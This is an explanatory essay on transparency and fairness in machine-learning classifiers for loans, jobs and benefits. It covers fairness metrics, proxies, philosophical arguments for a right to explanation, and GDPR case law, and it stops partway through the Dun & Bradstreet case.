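# Transparent machine-learning decisions as an ethical and legal requirement for fairness

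## Classifiers, consequential decisions and the meaning of transparency

Banks, employers, welfare offices and courts use computer programs to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a benefit or release from custody. Many of these programs are classifiers, which are trained on past cases and assign each new case to a category, such as "likely to repay" or "unlikely to repay". A consequential decision is one that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Many people believe that anyone subject to such a decision has a right to know how it was made. They usually call this transparency, and often want it for the sake of fairness. Both words have several meanings, so people who agree that a lender should be "transparent" and "fair" may want quite different things from the lender.

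### An invented lender

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with this formula:

score = income − debt − 1 for living in a certain postcode

Income and debt are in tens of thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 1 or more. An applicant with an income of 30,000, a debt of 20,000 and a home in that postcode scores 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the lender refuses the loan. An applicant with the same finances who lived outside that postcode would score 1 and get the loan.

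A learning algorithm can set those numbers without anyone at the lender choosing them. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy in machine learning, describes the usual procedure. The algorithm receives a set of past cases, each made up of inputs (also called features or attributes) and a label, which is the answer the program should learn to give. For the lender, the label is whether a past borrower repaid. The algorithm looks for a formula whose predictions match the labels. Its developers then measure the formula's accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions it makes on cases they kept out of training. Training could produce a penalty for the postcode if past borrowers there repaid less often than others with the same income and debt.

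If an employer trains a classifier using its managers' past hiring choices as labels, the classifier learns to imitate those managers, including their prejudices, and scores well on accuracy for doing so. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) therefore notes that lower accuracy may be the desired result where the accuracy came from past discrimination.

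The formula produces only a score. The lender turns that score into a decision by setting a threshold, which is a policy choice. At a threshold of 0, the applicant above would get the loan, but so would more people who go on to default. At a threshold of 2, the lender would avoid some of those defaults but turn away more people who would have repaid.

### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex, ethnicity or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. Technical papers often call it a "sensitive feature". Suppose the lender's applicants fall into two ethnic groups, A and B, of equal size. The formula does not use group membership, but 80% of group B and only 20% of group A live in the postcode for which it deducts a point.

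If there are 100 applicants from each group, the postcode holds 80 members of B and 20 of A, so anyone who guessed an applicant's group from the postcode alone would be right four times out of five. The postcode is a proxy, meaning a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. The penalty falls on four times as many members of B as of A, although the lender never asks anyone's ethnicity.

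A classifier can discriminate on a trait it never receives, because other inputs often allow it to reconstruct the missing one. For this reason, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject "fairness through unawareness", the idea that leaving out a protected attribute prevents discrimination. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) lists postcodes as possible proxies for race, personality tests for disability and keywords in a CV for gender. Leaving the attribute out can also make disparities harder to detect. In 2019 users and journalists complained that the Apple Card gave women much lower credit limits than men with similar or weaker finances. The card's algorithm did not take gender as an input, and Ferry and colleagues point out that this omission made it harder to look for the disparity and correct it.

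Feldman and colleagues measure the strength of a proxy by predicting the protected attribute from the other inputs and averaging the error rates for the two groups. Tossing a coin gives an average error of 50%. Using the lender's postcode gives 20%, since the guess is wrong for the 20% of B who live elsewhere and the 20% of A who live there. Feldman and colleagues prove that when the error is low enough, somebody could build a classifier on those inputs that treats the groups very unequally. The proof doesn't establish whether a particular lender's classifier does so, which depends on the whole formula and on the incomes and debts of both groups.

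### Outcome fairness

One way to judge a classifier is to compare its decisions or errors across groups. Researchers have many measures of this outcome fairness, three of which are especially common. In the formulas below, P(approved | B) means the share of group B that the lender approves.

**Demographic parity** requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | B) = P(approved | A)

**The disparate impact ratio** compares the same two rates by division:

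P(approved | B) ÷ P(approved | A)

A ratio of 1 means parity, and researchers commonly treat 0.8 or less as a warning.

**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires equal approval rates among the people who would in fact repay:

P(approved | B, would repay) = P(approved | A, would repay)

Experimenters often report demographic parity and equal opportunity as gaps, calculated as the disadvantaged group's rate minus the favoured group's. Zero is ideal, and a negative number means the disadvantaged group does worse. *Making ML models fairer through explanations* (Alves, Bhargava and colleagues, 2020) uses this convention.

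These measures can give opposite verdicts on the same decisions. Imagine an employer with the following applicants:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 40 | 20 |
| Hires | 50 | 30 |
| Hires who are able to do the job | 36 | 18 |

The employer hires 50% of the men and 30% of the women, a gap of −0.2 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.6, so it falls well short of demographic parity. It satisfies equal opportunity exactly, because it hires 90% of the able candidates in both groups (36 of 40 men and 18 of 20 women). Equalized odds, a stricter standard from the same paper by Hardt and colleagues, also requires equal hiring rates among people who would do badly. The employer fails this standard because it hires 14 of 60 unsuitable men (23%) and 12 of 80 unsuitable women (15%).

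Hardt and colleagues think demographic parity is the wrong target. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. When repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier, one that approves everyone who would repay and nobody else. Equal opportunity always permits the perfect classifier, but it requires data on who would repay. A lender learns this only by lending to people, so its own records contain little information about the creditworthy people it turned away. Equal opportunity also assumes the recorded outcomes are accurate, which is a strong assumption when the label is a manager's past opinion.

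Feldman and colleagues adapted the 0.8 benchmark from the "80 percent rule" (also called the four-fifths rule) of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) describes the rule as an initial screening tool, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises computer scientists who treat a low ratio as a legal finding. A claimant needs a proper statistical comparison with the relevant population and a causal link to the disputed practice, and the employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity.

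The guidelines that contain the rule may not remain in force for long. In June 2026 the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on the law, called the EEOC's regulations on validation studies unlawful. Those regulations explain how employers can justify a selection test that screens out one group more than another. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected that it would take a final step towards rescinding parts of the guidelines in November 2026, but it had not yet issued a final rule. The statute and case law still impose liability for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* explains. Researchers can keep using the ratio whatever happens to the guidelines, since it is just arithmetic.

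### Process fairness

Someone could accept all the lender's approval rates and still object to the postcode penalty because of how the lender makes its decisions, especially which inputs it uses. This concern is usually called process fairness.

The idea entered machine learning in 2016, when Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, proposed measuring it by asking people. They define a classifier's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its inputs fair to use. They asked 100 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about nine possible inputs for predicting reoffending. Using the number of prior offences seemed fair to 95% of them, age to 44%, gender to 26% and race to 21%. Support for using race rose to 42% if it made the prediction more accurate, and fell to 17% if it made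 black people more likely than white people to get a high risk rating.

Because the definition counts only people who accept all the inputs, one unpopular input is enough to give a classifier a low score. On these answers, no classifier that uses race can score above 0.21, whatever its other inputs. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the 512 combinations of the nine inputs. The most accurate was right 68% of the time and had a process fairness of 0.12. A classifier using prior offences alone was right 63% of the time and scored 0.95. The loss of five percentage points of accuracy is real, though perhaps smaller than many people would guess.

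Two 2018 papers examined why people object to an input. In *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues had 200 people judge each input and added a second case, New York police stops. They suggest that people care whether a trait is chosen, reliably measurable, private and causally related to the outcome. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues extended the list to eight properties and surveyed 576 people about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. A majority judged five of its ten kinds of input unfair for bail decisions. In a pilot survey, people cited relevance in 74% of their answers. The two properties closest to discrimination law, whether an input widens gaps between groups and whether group membership causes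 it, did not significantly improve predictions of people's fairness judgments.

One of those ten inputs was neighbourhood safety, which is closely related to the lender's postcode input. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people who disagreed about an input mostly disagreed about facts, such as whether it causes crime, and that they weighed the facts in much the same way when they agreed on them. If that holds for credit too, evidence about why people in the postcode default on loans might do more than moral argument to settle a dispute over the penalty. This is a hopeful reading, since the surveys asked online workers about American criminal justice, and the 2016 paper acknowledges that its respondents may not represent the population.

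Some later work uses the term more narrowly. Alves and colleagues take process fairness to require that the algorithm use no sensitive features when it makes a prediction. The invented lender meets this requirement if ethnicity is the only trait treated as sensitive, because its formula doesn't include ethnicity. Under the original definition, the lender's process fairness score depends on what people think of using the postcode, and they may well think worse of it once they learn who lives there.

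### Three things called transparency

Outsiders can compute outcome measures without seeing inside a classifier if they have the decisions, the real outcomes and each person's group. Assessing process fairness, however, requires knowing the classifier's inputs, so it depends on transparency. That term covers at least three things a lender might reveal.

*Disclosure of use* means telling applicants that a classifier was used in the decision. A refused applicant learns that a program scored the application, but not how it did so.

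*A general account* describes how the classifier treats everyone. The lender could publish its formula and threshold, or say more loosely that it weighs income against debt and takes location into account. Researchers call this a global explanation, and Fragkathoulas and colleagues consider it useful for checking a model against wider values such as fairness.

*Reasons for one decision* explain the result for a single applicant. For example, income added 3 points, while debt subtracted 2 and the postcode 1, leaving the total one point below the threshold. Researchers call this a local explanation, and Fragkathoulas and colleagues connect it with understanding, trusting or challenging a particular result.

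A lender can supply one of these and withhold the others. Suppose it writes to an applicant, "Your debt is too high for your income." This is true, because with a debt of 1 instead of 2 the applicant would have scored 1 and got the loan. But the postcode also made the difference, and the applicant can't learn that from the letter. The published formula would show the postcode penalty, but not whether the lender had recorded someone's debt wrongly. Even with both the letter and the formula, the applicant could not tell that the postcode is a proxy. They would also need to know that 80% of one group and 20% of the other live there, and the classifier does not contain that information about the town.

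### Secrecy and complexity

A closed model, or "black box", is one whose reasoning people cannot follow. Ferry and colleagues note that researchers use the label both when outsiders have no access to the model's internal workings and when the model is so complex that access would not help. Feldman and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2014, writing that a company may be unable to disclose its process and that even an open process may be hard to explain to a court. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* adds technical illiteracy as a separate cause of opacity. Many people could not read even the invented lender's formula if it were written as computer code.

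Opacity caused by secrecy and opacity caused by complexity need different remedies. If the lender keeps its three-term formula secret, it can end the opacity by publishing the formula, and the only obstacles are its commercial interests and whatever the law lets it withhold. If it replaces the formula with a neural network that combines hundreds of inputs through millions of learned weights, publishing every weight would not help the applicant, and even the lender's own staff could not trace the refusal. The lender would have to switch to a readable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to decision, or use a separate method to compute a post-hoc explanation of the network's output.

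It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a system is opaque because it is complex or only because it is secret. COMPAS uses many more inputs than the public records that the news organisation ProPublica assembled about the people it scored. Because the tool's full data were not available, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had to build their own classifiers from nine of the public inputs. Without access, a researcher cannot rule out that a secret scoring system is as simple as income minus debt minus one.

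## The ethical case that people are owed the reasons for a decision

A lender that publishes its formula gives up a trade secret, and one that replaces a neural network with a readable model may lose some accuracy. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several arguments for why a lender should accept these losses for the sake of a refused applicant. The arguments support different kinds of transparency, some of which a lender could provide without ever writing to an applicant.

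### Planning and self-defence

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) opens with Josef K., the protagonist of Kafka's *The Trial*. The authorities arrest K. and finally execute him without ever telling him the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't stay out of trouble by obeying them, and he can't defend himself. Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, D.C., where a school reform that began in 2009 introduced a complex, secret model to identify weak teachers. The city used the model's scores in deciding whom to fire, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

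K. and the teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. This is a cluster of three abilities: to have some say in what the rules are, to adjust one's conduct to meet them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. The argument runs as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever an institution has power over them and they cannot reasonably avoid it.
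2. Opaque rules and decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations.

This argument relies on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right is a limit on decision-makers' discretion that is necessary and feasible for preventing unacceptable results. If we accept that idea, the conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. The first premise is fairly easy to defend because it covers only the state and private institutions that control goods people can hardly do without, such as credit.

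The third premise is harder to defend. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs that required personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father filed a discrimination complaint with the EEOC based on that result, without any explanation from the employers. Evidence of the score seems to have been enough for him to object. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people would not know what to do with a red score. Someone who loses a job over a credit score is unlikely to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. To object, they need to know why the employer thinks the criterion is relevant.

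This reply shows that a layperson needs more than a bare fact, but not quite that they need an explanation, since a good advocate might also have helped. Vredenburgh thinks institutions should provide free experts and advocates, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers, because people have better uses for their time than studying every bureaucracy that affects them. An advocate would still have to learn the rule from somebody, though, so the premise holds in a weaker form.

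The fourth premise faces a dilemma because an explanation simple enough for anyone to follow may leave out too much to be useful, while a detailed one tailored to each person would cost institutions a great deal. Vredenburgh responds by limiting what the right requires. An institution has to state its rules at a high level, give its reasons for them, and provide general facts about what causes the results it rewards, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. It does not have to reconstruct how it reached each decision.

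Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates why a general explanation of how a system works may be enough. The government used an automated system to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The system assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. A casual worker might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging gives 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, so the worker appears to have claimed benefits while earning and receives a debt notice. Anyone who knows about the averaging can spot this mistake without seeing the calculation in their own case.

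The right would therefore require the invented lender to publish a general account of how it decides, including its formula, its threshold and its reasons for counting the postcode. An applicant could then work out how much debt to pay off, and could argue that the postcode rule is unfair. This serves fairness partly by allowing mistakes to be corrected, and partly because applicants who know the rules have an advantage over equally good ones who don't. Since a general account cannot reveal a typing error in one person's file, Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations where such an error would do more damage, for instance in a society where poorer people depend on loans to get an education. The right forbids using a system that allocates harms or entitlements if nobody can explain it well enough for people to follow its rules.

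### Due process when a program applies the rules

Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) made a case about government related to Vredenburgh's (2022). Due process is the American constitutional guarantee that the state will follow fair procedures before taking someone's life, liberty or property. An agency that decides an individual case must give the person notice and a chance to be heard. An agency that makes a general rule must usually let the public comment on it first. Each procedure makes up for weaknesses in the other, and both depend on clear statements of reasons.

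Citron argues that automated systems both make rules and decide individual cases, without following the safeguards for either. Programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, so they make policy that the public and the courts cannot review. The affected person then gets a notice that explains little and a hearing before an official who tends to assume the computer is right. Replacing officials with software does not remove any duty the state had to give people reasons.

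Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, recount that Colorado's benefits system applied more than 900 rules that the public never had a chance to comment on. It ended breast cancer patients' Medicaid coverage by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. Such systems often kept no record that could show the reason for a decision. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that set disabled people's hours of care, and it cut an amputee's hours on the ground that he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. A federal court stopped the state from using it.

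Calo and Citron note that wrong rules usually got into benefits systems through mistakes or inattention, and rarely through malice. Giving reasons therefore serves fairness here mainly by helping to correct errors. The argument supports giving reasons to the person who loses a benefit and publishing the rules in the code for everyone else. It rests on duties of the state, so it doesn't apply to a private lender.

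American courts use a cost-benefit test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how much procedure a person is due. Citron thinks this test works badly for software. If it would cost $100,000 to work out why a program wrongly denied one claimant $2,000, the inquiry is a waste of money judged on that claim alone. But if the same faulty rule denied 500 people the same amount, the inquiry recovers a million dollars.

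If the reason for explaining decisions is to stop wrongful denials, however, an agency that tests its software thoroughly may do more good than one that sends out careful explanations. Citron wants officials to take over some of the checking because individual hearings no longer catch enough mistakes. A contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) goes further and wants testing and error rates to be central to due process. The Arkansas case suggests that people may need both testing and explanations. The agency had failed to detect the errors, and they came to light only after people demanded reasons in court.

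### Respect for persons

Many people would feel wronged by a refusal given without reasons, even if the classifier behind it made no mistakes and did not discriminate. One attempt to explain this appeals to respect. The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished admiring people for their merits from recognition respect, which *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains as giving someone's personhood appropriate weight when deciding what to do. People can understand reasons and respond to them, and someone who makes a serious decision about a person but withholds the reasons gives that capacity no weight. The decision-maker therefore owes the person the reasons, even when the decision is correct and the explanation will change nothing.

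On this argument, fair treatment includes giving people reasons, whatever the outcome. The argument also supports the most personal kind of transparency, an honest account of a single decision given to the person it affects. The hypothetical lender's letter would not meet this standard, because it gave debt as the reason and left out the postcode.

Respect for people does not by itself establish that they are owed reasons, however. A decision-maker can show respect in other ways, such as hearing someone out beforehand or taking care over the decision. People also often owe no reasons for their decisions. Nobody has to justify turning down a marriage proposal, for example. The argument needs a further premise about why lenders and welfare offices are different, and the obvious candidates are the stakes of their decisions and their power over applicants.

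Another difficulty, which Taylor (2023) raises in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, is that asking for someone's reasons treats them as a rational being, and a classifier isn't one. In a passage that downes.ca quotes, Taylor compares the request to asking a cloud why it rained. One can reply that the applicant is really asking the lender's managers, who chose the data and the threshold and can explain why they count the postcode. This reply works less well for a network that combines hundreds of inputs, because its managers may be able to cite only its record of accuracy.

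In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that a decision-maker already owes the people affected duties of consideration when it makes the decision. These duties concern both how it forms its beliefs about them and how it acts on those beliefs, and the paper argues that using an opaque system can violate them. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, list the paper among recent work holding that informed self-advocacy needs to be grounded in a more basic concept. If Grant, Behrends and Basl are right, a lender fails an applicant when it acts on a score without being able to tell whether relevant considerations produced it. The lender would then be the first party that needs to understand the model, and explaining the decision afterwards would not undo the wrong.

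### Power and public explanation

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, begins by defining power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Software can concentrate this power. An individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts, but the head of the company behind COMPAS can now do so by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

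Lazar's argument has four steps:

1. Power over others is in tension with their liberty, their standing as equals and their collective control of their shared life.
2. Good results alone therefore cannot justify governing people. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have authorisation from the governed.
3. These conditions are met only if the governed can find out whether they are met. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
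4. The governed can find out only if those in power are able to explain their decisions.

An imaginary town illustrates the third step. The residents agree to appoint 100 litter constables, but a computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger claims to be a constable and orders someone to pick up a piece of litter. The stranger may be telling the truth, but nobody can check, so the order carries no authority, and the same is true of orders from any of the other constables.

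On this view, those in power owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. Lazar even says that someone who receives the right decision through an improper process may have no complaint, although everyone else does. Those in power must be able to give a reasonably competent citizen who asks a general account of the system that covers more than its formula. This account must show which rules and data the system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its decisions, and who authorised it. It does not have to explain every case or every weight in a neural network.

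Explanations serve fairness in two ways. They may reveal that a system treats like cases differently, and they help make citizens one another's equals, which matters even when nothing is wrong. Lazar acknowledges limits to what explanations can reveal about unequal treatment. One could test a system by changing only an applicant's recorded race, but a model that relies on proxies for race, like the invented lender's, can pass that test.

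The argument's scope and its fourth step remain open to question. Lazar applies the strictest requirements to those who govern, meaning those who set and enforce the norms by which an institution works, including some companies. This is plausible for a credit-scoring firm that most banks rely on, but much less so for a small lender with many competitors. The fourth step is open to question because citizens often trust experts to check things on their behalf. Huang and Grote describe such a division of labour for reliability, in which experts test and audit a model and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so properly. Whether such assurance would satisfy Lazar depends on how much citizens must be able to judge for themselves.

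### The charge of a double standard

A human loan officer can always give a reason, but it may not be the real one. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out that hunches and first impressions drive many human decisions, and that a well-groomed applicant may do better than a scruffy one. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent explanations afterwards, yet society still accepts the reasons they give. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that demanding an account of an algorithm's inner workings would be a double standard.

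Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanations but disagree with demands for too much detail. If Mary stays at home because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her decision without an account of her neurons. They think explanations of algorithmic decisions should meet the same standard, with a short statement of the factors that mattered. In 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed that regulators should be able to require more transparent systems in areas such as law, medicine and finance, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that this could keep the most capable systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

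Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard. Their main example is a Boeing 737 Max that crashed on a Lion Air flight, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle, and the control software pushed the plane's nose down. One could say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. Zerilli and colleagues recommend this kind of explanation, but it leaves out the important fact that the design relied so heavily on one sensor. People can inspect and change the design of software far more easily than the wiring of a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people are also more responsible for software design, and should hold it to a higher standard unless the burden is too great.

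Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument concerns models whose internal features correspond to no human concept, so that nobody can state the model's "reasons". They say that only the design of such models can be explained. That explanation may help an engineer, but a rejected applicant would learn little from the number of layers in a network. The argument seems to be a stronger reason to avoid using such models for consequential decisions than to explain their design.

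Others reply that people and programs differ in relevant ways. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that both are opaque but argues that human opacity is more stable, uniform and safe. People are prejudiced in familiar ways, whereas a classifier may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that one algorithm decides thousands of cases identically and that no lawyer can cross-examine it. Investigators can also run exact tests on an algorithm, but not on a loan officer, who can't repeat the same interview. If an applicant scores 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, they can change one input and run the case again.

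A third group denies that there is a double standard. Vredenburgh applies the right to human bureaucracies as well, including those in Kafka's fiction. Lazar observes that officials can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who authorised them without any insight into their own psychology. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, wants to keep the existing human standard for administrative decisions, because an agency that must answer questions in ordinary language stays responsible however it reached the decision. This is probably the best reply. Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case against anyone who demands an account of the network's inner workings, but the arguments from self-advocacy, due process and power mostly support demands that a well-run office already meets.

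### Accuracy and other goals

The philosopher Alex John London, writing about medicine in 2019, argued that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Lazar frames this objection as a choice between a treatment that doctors can explain and one they can't explain but that demonstrably works better. Most patients would take the second. If that is reasonable when life is at stake, it may seem odd to insist on reasons for a loan decision.

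Lazar replies that in medicine, researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same result. Consequential decisions elsewhere often lack these features. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another arrest, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Credit is an intermediate case, because a lender could test its classifier by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. But the lender's interests still differ from the applicant's, since a rule that is accurate enough to be profitable can be badly wrong about particular people.

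Lazar's other reply is that the objection proves too much, because one could equally defend a wise dictator by pointing to good results. This will persuade people who already think a lender's power resembles a government's, but others may reasonably see a difference. Vredenburgh concedes part of London's point too, accepting that the losses from a general ban on complex models would be too great, since accurate ones can help distribute benefits fairly.

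Maya Krishnan, by contrast, argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. On this view, treating a lack of interpretability as the problem mistakes one possible solution for the goal. Taylor similarly recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, arguing that the reasons people want are difficult or impossible to extract. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly aimed.

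These objections are strongest where reasons serve only to catch errors or discrimination. If an audit catches these better, Citron's argument supports using the audit. The objections are weaker against the interest in planning, because a report that a lender approves both ethnic groups at equal rates does not show a refused applicant how to qualify next year. They do not answer the claim that respect or political equality requires reasons for their own sake. Someone who rejects that claim has to say why a person should accept an unexplained refusal merely because the system performs well overall.

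Even sympathetic writers doubt that one explanation can serve every purpose. Huang and Grote distinguish between justifying the use of a model, helping people get a better decision next time, and giving them grounds to have a past decision revoked. Telling an applicant that an extra 5,000 dollars of income would have secured the loan may help them get a better decision next time. But if the lender recorded their income wrongly, the same explanation could lead them to try to earn more when their actual income was already enough.

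## What European law requires

Philosophers disagree about whether a lender owes refused applicants a general account of its system or the reasons for each decision. European lawyers disagreed for almost nine years about a similar question under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The EU's highest court settled most of the dispute in February 2025. By then the EU had passed three newer laws that each give a right to an explanation under different conditions.

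### The GDPR's provisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter rules cover "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among these categories, although discrimination law covers both.

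In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a decision counts as "solely" automated under Article 22 unless human involvement is meaningful. A company therefore cannot avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on every result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the same approach in April 2023, when it found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating several drivers' accounts.

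Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, along with its significance and expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked. Article 22 does not mention explanations, and a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71. Recitals are the numbered statements that come before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

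### The dispute over a right to explanation

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted that the GDPR would in effect let people ask why an algorithm made a decision about them. They thought an explanation should at least show how the inputs relate to the prediction, for example whether a model is less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority.

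Goodman and Flaxman also noticed that the rules on special categories are ambiguous. The rules could restrict only the invented lender's use of ethnicity itself, or also its use of proxies for ethnicity, such as the postcode. The broader reading would catch more discrimination, but it would be hard to obey because almost every input in a large dataset correlates slightly with some protected attribute.

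Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They separated explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision, and argued that the GDPR guarantees only the general kind. They had three main arguments:

- Only the recital mentions an explanation of the decision reached. The European Parliament had wanted this right in the binding text, and the final version left it out, which suggests that the legislators meant to exclude it.
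- Organisations usually have to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 before they have made any decision, so it can only describe the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words and should therefore mean the same thing.
- Article 22 covers only decisions without real human involvement, so even a genuine right would help few people.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles took the opposite view in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who receives it, and that people need it to exercise their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are separate. Most classifiers always give the same output for the same inputs, so a person who fully understands the system and knows their own data can work out the specific decision.

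This is true of the invented lender, since anyone with its formula and threshold can work out a refusal themselves. But an applicant who receives only a general description of a large neural network still doesn't know what to contest, which makes the right to contest a decision nearly useless. This is probably the best argument against the narrow reading.

### SCHUFA and the credit agencies

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a case about who had made the decision to refuse a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also said that it only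 supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA would have no duty because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

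The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it. A credit agency therefore needs one of the exceptions. This may be harder for an agency than for a lender, because an agency usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it must rely on their explicit consent or a national law.

Part of a German provision on credit scores prohibited the use of scores calculated only from address data and required that people be notified before their address was used in a score. The invented lender could meet the first condition because it also counts income and debt, but it would have to tell applicants that it uses their address. The German court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with the GDPR, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production.

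The judgment does not specify how much influence counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A bank that refuses nearly every low scorer clearly draws strongly on the score, but the answer is less certain for a bank whose staff look at each file and approve a third of them.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the content of an explanation

The case that settled what an explanation must contain arose when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman known as CK a phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested, contrary to the assessment, that her credit was very good.

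In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by failing to give CK meaningful information. That ruling became final, but the agency told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce it on the ground that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what she should receive:

- the data about her that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
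- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

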